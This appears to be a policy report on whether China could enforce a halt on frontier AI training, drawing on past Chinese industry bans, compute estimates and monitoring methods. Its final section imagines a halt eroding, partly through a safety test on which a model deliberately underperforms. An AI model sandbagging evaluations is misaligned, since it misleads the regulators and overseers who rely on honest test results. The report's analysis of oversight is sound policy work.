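In March 2026, Chinese officials called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On April 27, the NDRC announced that China's foreign investment review had prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and that the parties had to undo it. Meta had said the deal met all legal requirements. By then, Manus employees were working in Meta's Singapore offices, and Meta had begun building Manus's technology into Instagram, according to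 eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026).

Meta gave up the company anyway. The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup* reports that the founders and three earlier investors bought back the shares at the original $2 billion valuation. Regulators wanted to restore the old ownership, so they barred new investors from the buyback. Even so, Tencent took over the stake held by the American venture capital firm Benchmark and became the largest outside investor. Manus formally resumed independent operations on September 1, a little over four months after the order, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. In October, its parent company raised more than $500 million.

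The case shows that moving a company's headquarters does little to protect it from state control when its founders can still be called back to China. It is less informative about secret work, because Meta had publicly announced the purchase and officials did not have to discover it.

### The Ant Group halt and the platform crackdown

The biggest test of the party-state's power over private technology companies began with Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay. Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020, at a valuation of more than $300 billion. It planned to raise at least $34 billion, which would have been the largest share offering in history. On October 24, Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech in Shanghai that criticised financial regulators and said Chinese banks thought like pawnshops.

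On November 2, four regulators called in Ma and Ant's two top executives. Regulators also published draft rules that day that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Only about 2% of the credit Ant arranged was on its own books. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on November 3, and Ant suspended the Hong Kong listing within hours. The company apologised to investors and did not contest the decision. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi Jinping had personally made the decision.

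Regulators stopped Ant's listing in a day but took almost three years to restructure the company. They told Ant to become a financial holding company, which brought it under supervision similar to a bank's. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and that July regulators closed the case with a fine of about $1 billion. A share buyback the same month valued Ant at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its value before the halt.

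By then the campaign had reached most of the Chinese internet industry. In December 2020, the market regulator began investigating Alibaba for pressuring merchants to sell only on its sites. In April 2021, it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), and Alibaba publicly accepted the penalty. Days later, regulators called in 34 internet companies and gave them a month to correct their own violations. Other orders limited children's online gaming to about three hours a week and shut down most for-profit school tutoring.

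Didi, the ride-hailing company, came closest to defying the government. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had reportedly suggested that Didi delay its New York listing but had not forbidden the listing, and Didi went ahead on June 30, 2021. Two days later, the CAC opened a security review, and on July 4 it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022 and received a fine of about $1.2 billion the next month. Other executives could conclude that a suggestion from the CAC is not really optional. But the case also shows that a large company may go ahead when officials have only hinted, so an order to pause AI training would have to be explicit.

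The crackdown was very expensive, although it is hard to say how much of the loss it caused. Alibaba and Tencent together lost more than $1 trillion in market value between their peaks and October 2022, but strict COVID lockdowns, rising American interest rates and the threat that Chinese companies would be delisted from American exchanges also pushed prices down. Venture investment in China stayed high in 2021, as investors moved from consumer apps to chips and other industries that Beijing favoured, then fell sharply in 2022, when it was falling in most of the world.

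Beijing began to ease off in March 2022. After a meeting led by Liu He, the vice-premier in charge of the economy, the government promised to finish the campaign soon and support markets, and an index of Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong rose by 22% that day. The economy was in trouble. Shanghai was about to enter a two-month lockdown, and by July urban youth unemployment had reached nearly 20%. By the end of the year, the leadership was asking internet companies to create jobs and compete internationally. Slow growth probably best explains the timing, although regulators had also achieved much of what they wanted from Ant and Alibaba and so had less reason to continue.

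Enforcement in China often follows this pattern, with a short, intense drive ordered from above and then a laxer period. Scholars call it campaign-style enforcement. It would suit a pause of a few months, but a longer pause would have to last through the next economic slump, when officials would again want technology companies to grow.

### Could a company refuse?

Two recent studies give very different impressions of how independent China's private AI companies are. CNAS argues that the Party erases the boundaries between the state, the military and the private sector. It cites the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and concludes that no Chinese company has "the legal basis or political space to refuse" the Party's requests. CNAS also acknowledges that practical obstacles slow the military's adoption of commercial AI.

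Cheng and Lim describe a more collaborative relationship, in which the state invests in companies, regulates them and buys from them, while founders keep control of daily operations. Local governments steer companies with subsidies, tax breaks and cheap land, and regulators sometimes relax enforcement in new fields. Companies also help shape the rules. Cheng and Lim argue that Beijing deliberately avoids tighter control because private companies can move faster than state-owned ones and foreign governments are less suspicious of them.

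CNAS is more convincing on whether companies would openly refuse an order. Ant, Alibaba and Manus gave way once they received a formal order, and the companies that wanted Nvidia's chip gave way to an informal one. Cheng and Lim's evidence does not really contradict this. It comes mostly from company charters, contracts and annual reports, and they say public documents do not capture every channel of state influence. An instruction from a senior official, for example, would not appear in an annual report. If the leadership told DeepSeek to stop a training run, DeepSeek would almost certainly agree.

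But CNAS's argument is mainly about the Party asking companies for help, not ordering them to give up their most important work. A company can agree to an order and then do as little as possible to comply. Cheng and Lim's account is more useful here because it includes companies that negotiate over rules and local governments that want their AI companies to succeed. Hangzhou's government, for example, would have little to gain from reporting a violation by DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are both based there, to Beijing. Developers might also argue that a new training run was just an update to an existing model, and officials would need enough technical knowledge to challenge that claim.

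### Could a company keep training in secret?

A recent case involving DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests that Chinese regulators can miss much of what AI companies do. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of misusing its Claude models. It alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed their users' requests to Claude. According to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*, Anthropic counted more than 23 million such exchanges from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Some allegedly contained Chinese police data or footage from cameras near military sites.

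The CAC summoned all seven companies and then sent officials to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices to question executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, citing The Information. Officials had not decided on any penalties by late September, according to etnet's *AI股｜傳DeepSeek和月之暗面遭內地調查*. Anthropic competes with both companies, and its allegations may be wrong in part. But if they are right, two of China's best-known AI companies sent sensitive Chinese data to an American company for weeks, and the CAC seems to have found out only when that company published a report.

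The Ministry of Public Security inspected registered AI models and services across China in 2026 and found problems with training data at more than 60% of the companies it inspected, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*. One leading developer had left the vetting and training of its outsourced data labellers entirely to suppliers. Some companies did not follow their own written policies. The ministry's cybersecurity bureau warned that filing a model is an entry procedure and does not prove that the model is safe, according to Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*.

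These findings don't show that a company could easily hide a frontier training run. Police may have chosen companies they already suspected, and sloppy paperwork is a much smaller offence than defying the leadership. The 1,245 generative AI services that had completed filing by the end of October are far too many to watch closely, but a pause would mainly concern about half a dozen developers, and the CAC could station officials at all of them. A large run also occupies thousands of chips for weeks and involves many employees, any of whom might reveal it.

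Beijing would find it harder to monitor computing centres abroad, where its inspectors have no authority. Chinese developers have relied heavily on rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on this kind of remote access. Tencent is now considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. If that leads them to train more of their models in China, the American restrictions will have made it easier for Beijing to monitor them.

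## What happened when Beijing ordered other industries to stop?

Since 2013, the Chinese government has ordered several industries, and one line of research, to stop or cut back sharply. Large companies usually complied within months. Some of the activity continued on a smaller scale and was better hidden, especially where customers still wanted it and local officials had little reason to look for it. Unlike the halt of Ant Group's listing, which concerned a single famous company, the orders below covered activities that many people could carry out, often out of sight.

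### Cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin mining is the closest match to AI training, because both fill warehouses with specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. The machines compete to solve a puzzle by guessing, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Miners measure computing power in guesses per second, and an exahash is a billion billion guesses.

In May 2021, a committee of China's cabinet announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. China's share of the world's mining had already fallen from 75% to 46%, according to Fortune (2021). Provinces then acted quickly. On June 18, Sichuan, where cheap hydropower had attracted many miners, ordered 26 suspected mining projects to close by June 20, according to CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown*. Electricity companies had to search their customer lists for more mines and cut off any they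 found.

Analysts cited by Fortune estimated that more than 70% of China's bitcoin mining capacity went offline in a single week that June. Worldwide mining power had averaged 127 exahashes per second just before the Sichuan order, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge*. By June 27 it had fallen to 57.

In September, the state's economic planner and ten other agencies banned new cryptocurrency mines nationwide and told provinces to phase out existing ones. Banks had to call in their loans to miners, and mines awaiting closure had to pay at least 0.3 yuan extra per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Sichuan charged 2 yuan extra, more than double the normal commercial price. Courts also began to treat mining contracts as void, so a miner whose partner broke a deal could no longer sue for the lost income.

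The best-known measurements, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, put China's share of the world's bitcoin mining at zero in July and August 2021, 22% in September and 21% in January 2022, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. The centre's researchers think it more likely that many miners kept working through the summer and hid their location with foreign proxy services, so China's share probably never fell to zero. The data come from a few mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines, and cover only about a third of the world's mining, according to the centre.

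The Cambridge series stops in January 2022. The latest estimate, in Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), gives China 12.2% of the world total in the third quarter of 2026, down from 14.1% in late 2025 but still third behind the United States and Russia. Philpot attributes part of the decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, but the price of bitcoin had also halved, which pushed older machines offline almost everywhere.

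China's share of mining has fallen, but its illegal miners probably do more computing today than the legal industry did just before the ban. Philpot puts Chinese mining at about 115 exahashes per second, while a 46% share in April 2021 would have been between 70 and 90, though the two sources use different methods. Today's miners need much less electricity for this computing because newer machines are more efficient.

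Local protection helped some mines survive for years. In 2017, Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, helped arrange a $1.69 billion deal for a "supercomputer computing service center" that was actually a bitcoin mine, according to TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban* (2021). At one point the mine ran more than 160,000 machines, and Xiao had officials fake statistics and reclassify its electricity use, according to VOI's *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison*. *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (Shen, 2023) reports that the mine used a tenth of the city's power and that Xiao told the company to put on a performance for visiting inspectors. In 2023 a court jailed Xiao for life, both for abuse of power and for taking about 125 million yuan in bribes.

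### School tutoring

The tutoring ban hit a much larger industry, worth at least $100 billion in 2019. Government agencies had tried since 1988 to lighten pupils' workload, but their rules were vague and hard to monitor, according to *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026). The order issued on July 24, 2021 by the central offices of the Party and the cabinet was specific. Companies that taught school subjects to children in grades one to nine had to become non-profits. They could not raise money on financial markets, advertise, teach at weekends or during holidays, or teach in person after 8:30 on weekday evenings, and regulators could monitor their bank accounts.

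By November 1, 40% of the country's 128,000 offline tutoring firms were gone (Global Times, *China's offline tutoring firms decrease by 40%*, 2021). By late December, more than 80% had closed or moved into other business (Jiangsu Department of Education, 2021). Two months later, only 9,728 remained, and all 25 publicly listed tutoring companies had stopped teaching school subjects to primary and middle school pupils (Zou, *Number of tutoring institutions plummets*, 2022).

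Beijing accepted large economic losses from its tutoring ban. *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the ban eliminated more than three million job openings in four months and reduced tax revenue by at least 11 billion yuan over 18 months. Arts and sports schools, which the government wanted to grow, also shrank, partly because their owners often owned tutoring businesses too.

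It is less clear whether children now receive less tutoring. A Peking University household survey found that only 13.5% of pupils had off-campus academic tutoring in 2023, according to Caixin Global's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024). Average household spending on this tutoring fell from 2,454 yuan in 2021 to 1,508 yuan in 2022, according to Caixin Global's *From cram schools to smart tablets, AI fuels China's new edtech boom* (2026), and tutoring's share of education budgets then recovered slightly.

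Liu and colleagues found the opposite. They surveyed about 10,000 mothers in late 2023 and compared cities that enforced the ban strictly with those that did not. Stricter enforcement led to more tutoring and higher spending, mainly because parents switched from classes to private tutors. The mothers had to recall details from as far back as 2019, and the online sample was better educated than the general population, so the result may not hold nationally. But parents may hesitate to report illegal tutoring in any survey, which would make the Peking University figure too low.

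In both surveys, richer families kept their tutors. The South China Morning Post reports that most remaining tutors work underground and that parents need connections as well as money to find one. Some local officials became less vigilant after the initial shock wore off, and in early 2024 the education ministry had to issue a new notice calling for vigorous enforcement.

### Gene-edited babies

He Jiankui's case is the only one of the five in which Beijing restrained research. He was a biophysicist in Shenzhen who announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, twin girls whose embryos he had altered to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003, but breaking them was not a crime.

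The health ministry ordered an investigation within a day of the news. The science ministry suspended the work of everyone involved the same week. In January 2019, provincial investigators reported that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and deliberately avoided supervision, and his university fired him. In December 2019, a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. A third gene-edited child had been born by then.

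After the case, China made implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime, punishable since March 2021 by up to seven years in prison. In 2024 the science ministry published guidelines that ruled out all clinical research of this kind. No second case in China became public in the years after the trial. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to laboratory research, proposing to edit mouse embryos and human embryos that could not develop into babies.

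Officials had little trouble making scientists comply, and more than 100 Chinese researchers had publicly condemned the experiment within a day or so. Officials did much worse at detecting it. He Jiankui had recruited couples for well over a year, and the authorities acted only after journalists had found the trial's registration and he had posted videos about the twins. If he had kept quiet, the children might have grown up without any official knowing about the experiment. Chinese regulators seem to have learned about it from the news, as with the AI companies that Anthropic accused in 2026.

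### Air pollution from 2013 to 2017

In September 2013, after a winter of severe smog, the cabinet published a five-year plan to clean the air. The plan set targets for 2017, including a 25% cut in fine particles around Beijing, without banning any industry outright. It left provinces and cities to close old factories, fit filters and replace coal.

Local governments had every reason to cheat. Steel mills in Hebei, the province around Beijing, paid taxes and provided jobs.

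Officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, interfered with monitors and delayed enforcement. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton into the air intakes of monitors, and a court convicted seven people in 2017.

Beijing responded by taking pollution measurement away from local governments. Greenstone and colleagues' *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022) compared the readings that cities reported just before and just after they switched to automatic monitors that sent data straight to the central government. Reported levels of coarse particles jumped by 35% and stayed at the higher level. The earlier figures had been far too low, since the air itself had not suddenly become dirtier.

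At the start of 2016, the central government also began sending its own inspection teams to the provinces. Officials of ministerial rank led the teams and answered to the national leadership. By the end of 2017, the teams had reached every province and disciplined about 18,000 officials. In April 2017, the environment ministry sent another 5,600 inspectors to Beijing and 27 surrounding cities for a year.

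The plan met its main targets. Beijing's average level of fine particles fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017. New emission standards and cleaner fuels caused much of the drop, and favourable weather in late 2017 also helped, so inspections were only partly responsible.

Enforcement was also crude. Some cities removed coal stoves before the replacement gas heating was ready, and in December 2017 the ministry had to let people burn coal again. Cheating also returned. In March 2021, the environment minister made an unannounced visit to Tangshan, a steel city in Hebei, and found four mills that had ignored production limits and forged their records.

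### CFC-11

CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. China agreed under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, to stop producing it, and reported that it had done so by 2007.

In 2018, American scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than it should have, which meant someone was making it again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. One manufacturer said local officials phoned ahead when city inspectors were coming, so the factory could shut for the day.

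*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island that measure the gas many times a day. Readings rose above the normal background when the wind blew from eastern China. The researchers combined the size of these spikes with models of how the air had moved to estimate where the gas came from and how much was emitted. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The stations receive little air from western China, so the researchers could not rule out sources there.

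In 2018, the environment ministry inspected foam factories across the country and tightened supervision of plants that produce the raw material for CFC-11. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021) used the same two stations and found that annual CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes by 2019, back to their level before 2013. Emissions of related chemicals had begun to fall a year or two earlier, so production may have started to decline before the scandal broke. The general pollution inspections of 2017 are one possible reason.

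### What separated success from failure

| Case | How visible was it? | Did local officials gain from it? | Who enforced the order? | Did Beijing want the industry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Large mines very, small ones much less | Often, through power sales and investment | Mainly provinces and power companies | No |
| Tutoring | Companies very, private tutors hardly | Somewhat, through jobs and taxes | Mainly local governments | Not for profit |
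| Gene-edited babies | Hardly, until He announced them | Very little | Provincial investigators, on central orders | Wanted the research, not the births |
| Air pollution | Very, to anyone outdoors | Yes, through heavy industry | Central inspectors from 2016 | Yes, but cleaner |
| CFC-11 | Hardly on the ground, clearly from abroad | Somewhat | Environment ministry from 2018 | No |

How visible an activity was seems to have mattered most to whether Beijing could stop it. Beijing closed bitcoin mines that used as much power as a small town and tutoring chains with signs above their doors, but it struggled with mining machines scattered across many buildings and tutors teaching in private flats. Foreign measurements could make up for poor visibility at home. The American embassy in Beijing had published its own air readings since 2008, which made the official figures harder to believe, and the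 Korean and Japanese stations did the same for CFC-11.

Local incentives explain much of the rest. Beijing makes policy but depends on provinces, cities and counties to carry it out. Local leaders need revenue and jobs, and for decades they have won promotion partly by delivering growth. If a ban would close a profitable local business, they may enforce it slowly or help the business hide, as Xiao did in Fuzhou. Beijing often can't tell, because most of its information comes from the same officials.

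Beijing usually gets around this problem with campaign-style enforcement. The leadership declares one goal a political priority, sets deadlines and punishes a few officials as examples. For a time, an official risks more by protecting a local company than by closing it. But nobody can treat every goal as the top priority, and when attention moves on, the old incentives return. The tutoring ban followed this pattern closely.

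Central inspectors and automatic monitors can make the effect last longer, since they give Beijing information that local officials don't control. The best evidence for this comes from air pollution, although the Tangshan mills show that factories can still cheat when monitoring relies on their own records. Five cases are too few to separate these causes properly, and in several of them Beijing used more than one measure at once.

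### Where the comparisons with AI break down

Bitcoin mining is easier to hide than frontier training. Each machine works almost independently, so a miner can scatter a few thousand of them over dozens of sites. Chips that train a frontier model have to exchange data constantly, so developers usually keep them together in very large AI data centres. But an inspector who finds a bitcoin machine has found a violation, because the machine can only mine, whereas the chips in an AI data centre could be serving ordinary customers.

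Mining also moved abroad, but Beijing didn't mind because it had decided that mining wasted electricity and contributed little to the economy. The American share of the world's mining rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 35.4% in August, according to Rauchs, and by the end of the year the network had recovered almost all the computing power it had lost. If a Chinese AI pause sent the same share of frontier development to the United States, Chinese leaders would see it as a disaster.

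Tutoring involved millions of parents and teachers, whereas very few companies train frontier models. Public demand would also be weaker. A parent whose child loses a tutor fears that other children will get ahead, but Doubao or Kimi users could keep using the existing model and might hardly notice a pause.

In He Jiankui's case, Beijing prohibited one use of a technology and allowed research on embryos to continue. That is more like banning the release of a dangerous model than banning its training. He Jiankui also had almost no allies, no company depended on gene-edited babies, and no rival country was racing to produce them.

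The clean-air plan was closer to a slowdown than a pause, since factories could keep operating if they polluted less. Officials could also measure air pollution every hour in every city, whereas nobody has an equally simple measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

Foam makers could switch from CFC-11 to legal chemicals at a modest cost, but an AI developer has no obvious substitute for a more capable model. Foreign scientists can also measure CFC-11 without China's permission because it drifts across borders, while a training run releases nothing as distinctive for them to measure.

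The biggest difference is that Beijing considered most of these activities harmful or dispensable, while it regards AI as strategic. Heavy industry is a partial exception, but there Beijing mostly asked for cleaner production and closed the oldest plants. Central and local governments have both invested public money in AI. A pause would require local officials to restrain an industry that Beijing had told them to build. After watching earlier campaigns fade, many would probably expect this one to fade too.

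## Could Beijing enforce a halt on training frontier models?

Beijing could probably stop the largest training runs in China for several months, but stopping them for several years would be much harder, mainly because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. In either case, officials would have to define which training is banned, find the data centres able to do it, monitor them, and punish companies that broke the ban.

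### Defining the banned training

The simplest way to define a halt is as a limit on the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. China's draft export controls already contain a figure of 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk points out that a 2023 American executive order used the same number and that California's AI safety law does too.

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be too high for a pause. The largest Chinese training runs so far have used about a fifth of that, so every Chinese lab could still build a better model than it has now. To halt training at China's current level, officials would need a limit of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

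Beijing would also have to decide what counts towards a limit on training computation. Much of today's training comes after the initial run, for example when a model attempts thousands of problems and the developer's software rewards the right answers. A developer can also start from an existing model's weights and call the result an update. If the limit applied to each run separately, a company could stop just below it and start another run from the same weights. The limit would therefore have to cover all the computing that went into a model and any earlier models it was built from.

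### How big a forbidden run would be

Take a run of 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a yardstick. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, but chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a more realistic sustained rate. The run then takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

With 30,000 chips, the company would finish in about 97 days. The table compares this with smaller runs at the same rate. The entry for DeepSeek V3, a model from late 2024, uses the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed.

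| Run | Operations | Days on 30,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 97 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 1,200 |
| Largest Chinese runs so far | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 19 | 6,000 |
| The worked example | 10²⁶ | 97 | 30,000 |
| The same capability after three years of efficiency gains | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 12 | 3,750 |

The last row assumes that better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. That rate is only an illustration, but the computing needed is certainly falling. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers focused more on efficiency after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, including ways to compress models and adapt them with less computing. A fixed limit on computing would therefore allow more capable models every year.

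### Why it would be hard to hide

A cluster of 30,000 chips would need about 34 megawatts day and night for three months, as much as 26,000 average American homes use. This estimate uses the ratio in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, where 1.9 gigawatts runs enough chips to match the speed of about 1.7 million H100s.

In China, the company would have to get that power from a state-owned grid operator. It would also need land, which the state owns in cities, and any business that rents out computing needs a telecoms licence. Officials could start by using these records to list the sites large enough for a banned training run. Many factories also use more than 34 megawatts, but officials could rule them out by checking whether a site ships goods.

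A company that wanted to cheat would do better to use a large data centre that officials already knew about, because from outside the forbidden training run would look like heavy use by cloud customers. Finding the data centre is easier than checking what its chips are doing, so enforcers would spend most of their effort on checking the chips.

### China's supply of chips

Nobody knows exactly how much compute China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips from every known source and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

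| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | What officials in Beijing could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Companies' contracts and payments |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Chipmakers' sales records |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Customs records and purchase approvals |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Very little on paper |

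In a companion article with the same title, ChinaTalk started from demand. It estimated how much computing Chinese chatbots, surveillance systems, video generators and training runs need, and also reached 2.8 million chips. The match offers limited reassurance because it depends on a guess that 20% of all the chips are working at any moment. The estimate would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

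Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while ChinaTalk's total implies about 14%. Most of the gap exists because Epoch AI leaves out rented and smuggled chips and counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately estimates smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, which is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate.

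For a pause, the number of chips used for training matters more than the total number of chips. ChinaTalk estimates that only about 128,000 H100-equivalents are dedicated to training, enough for four runs like the worked example at once. One such run would also use nearly a quarter of the computing that ChinaTalk thinks all Chinese developers devote to training in a year. These figures rest on one disclosed DeepSeek run and a lot of guesswork, but even if they are too low by a factor of three, a company could not easily divert that much computing without someone noticing.

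A few companies hold most of China's advanced AI chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have probably built up large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, and they are also first in line for the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu have much smaller reserves. Epoch AI's figures do not separate Chinese buyers by company, so the exact shares are unknown, at least outside China.

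Suppliers shipped about two million AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nvidia supplied 34% of them, Huawei 28%, Alibaba's chip unit 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's chip unit 4% and Hygon 3%. Around half were types that companies often use to run models rather than train them.

Beijing has strong control over this supply of chips. Huawei depends on one state-backed manufacturer, SMIC, to make its main AI chip, and was aiming for about 750,000 of them in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Imports of Nvidia chips need official approval. In early November, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland in bulk, according to a Reuters report in Exame's *A Nvidia perde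 terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). That is 20 times the number in the worked example. Beijing was holding them back to help Chinese chipmakers, even though no pause was in force.

### Data centres abroad

The largest gap in Beijing's ability to enforce a halt is the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia, while DeepSeek trained at home (*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, republished in The Irish Times, 2025). *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in foreign data centres in the summer of 2026. ChinaTalk doubts that these chips are much use for large training runs, citing the delay in sending data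 to and from China. That seems wrong, because chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same building.

One planned ByteDance cluster would by itself be big enough for the worked example. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that it would have about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and likely cost more than $2.5 billion. A B200 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the cluster, which would be in Malaysia, could finish 10²⁶ operations in about a month. ByteDance also has AI teams in Singapore and the United States, so it would not need to send many engineers abroad.

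Chinese inspectors could not enter that data centre, but Beijing would still have power over the parent company, whose executives and most of whose staff are in China, and it could demand to see the contracts. The draft export controls would give it another means of enforcement. Deploying a covered model abroad would count as exporting technology, according to The Straits Times, and ChinaTalk lists the saved copies that developers make during training among the controlled items. For now the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, but officials could stop issuing them during a pause.

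American policy may close much of the gap first. A rule from November 2026 requires an American licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, a fortieth of the number in the worked example. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), which means until about mid-February 2027.

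Chinese companies expected the rule and tried to reserve foreign computing capacity before it came out, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. Some may now rent through middlemen in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Computing that a company hides from Washington will also be harder for Beijing to see.

### Monitoring and punishment

Inside China, the number of sites to watch depends on the size of training run the limit covers. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's estimate comes to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most 60 clusters of 30,000. For a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which 6,000 chips could finish in the same 97 days, the maximum rises to about 300 clusters. The real numbers are lower because many chips are in small groups or are too weak for this work.

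Inspectors at each site would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Demand from chatbot users falls at night, while a training run keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock and exchanging data with one another. The difference is getting harder to see because in much of the newer training, a model generates answers, which looks much like serving customers.

The best evidence would be the data centre's own records of which jobs ran on which chips. A company could forge these, so inspectors would want to compare them with electricity use and network traffic. They could also require developers to save a copy of each model at regular intervals during training. An inspector can then check whether the company has described the run honestly by repeating a short stretch of training from one copy and seeing whether it produces the next copy.

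China has no corps of inspectors who can enforce a halt on training frontier models, but it has some of the infrastructure. RAND describes a national network that China is building to pool computing from public and private data centres. If frontier developers had to run their jobs through such a network, officials could see large runs as they started.

Punishing a company would be the easiest step. The state already has power over launches, chip orders and travel, and it could also cut off the company's electricity.

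### How enforcement could fail

*A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, sets out one of the most demanding versions of a halt, a treaty that would stop work on the most powerful models for 20 years. National regulators, free from political interference, would enforce the ban and could shut down training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. Chinese regulators could get these powers fairly easily, but not the political independence, so a ban could fail in at least three ways.

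The regulator could give way a little at a time. Suppose a developer asks to exceed the limit slightly for a medical project, and city officials support the request. The regulator agrees, then accepts a low estimate of another run's size, then accepts the result of a safety test on which the model deliberately did badly. No single concession looks like the end of the halt, but after a year or two the company has a model well beyond the limit. This is probably the most serious of the three dangers, because nobody has to break a rule openly. It also depends most on the leadership. While Xi Jinping and his colleagues clearly want the halt, the regulator's lack of independence hardly matters, and may even help. If they waver, no one below them can keep the halt in force.

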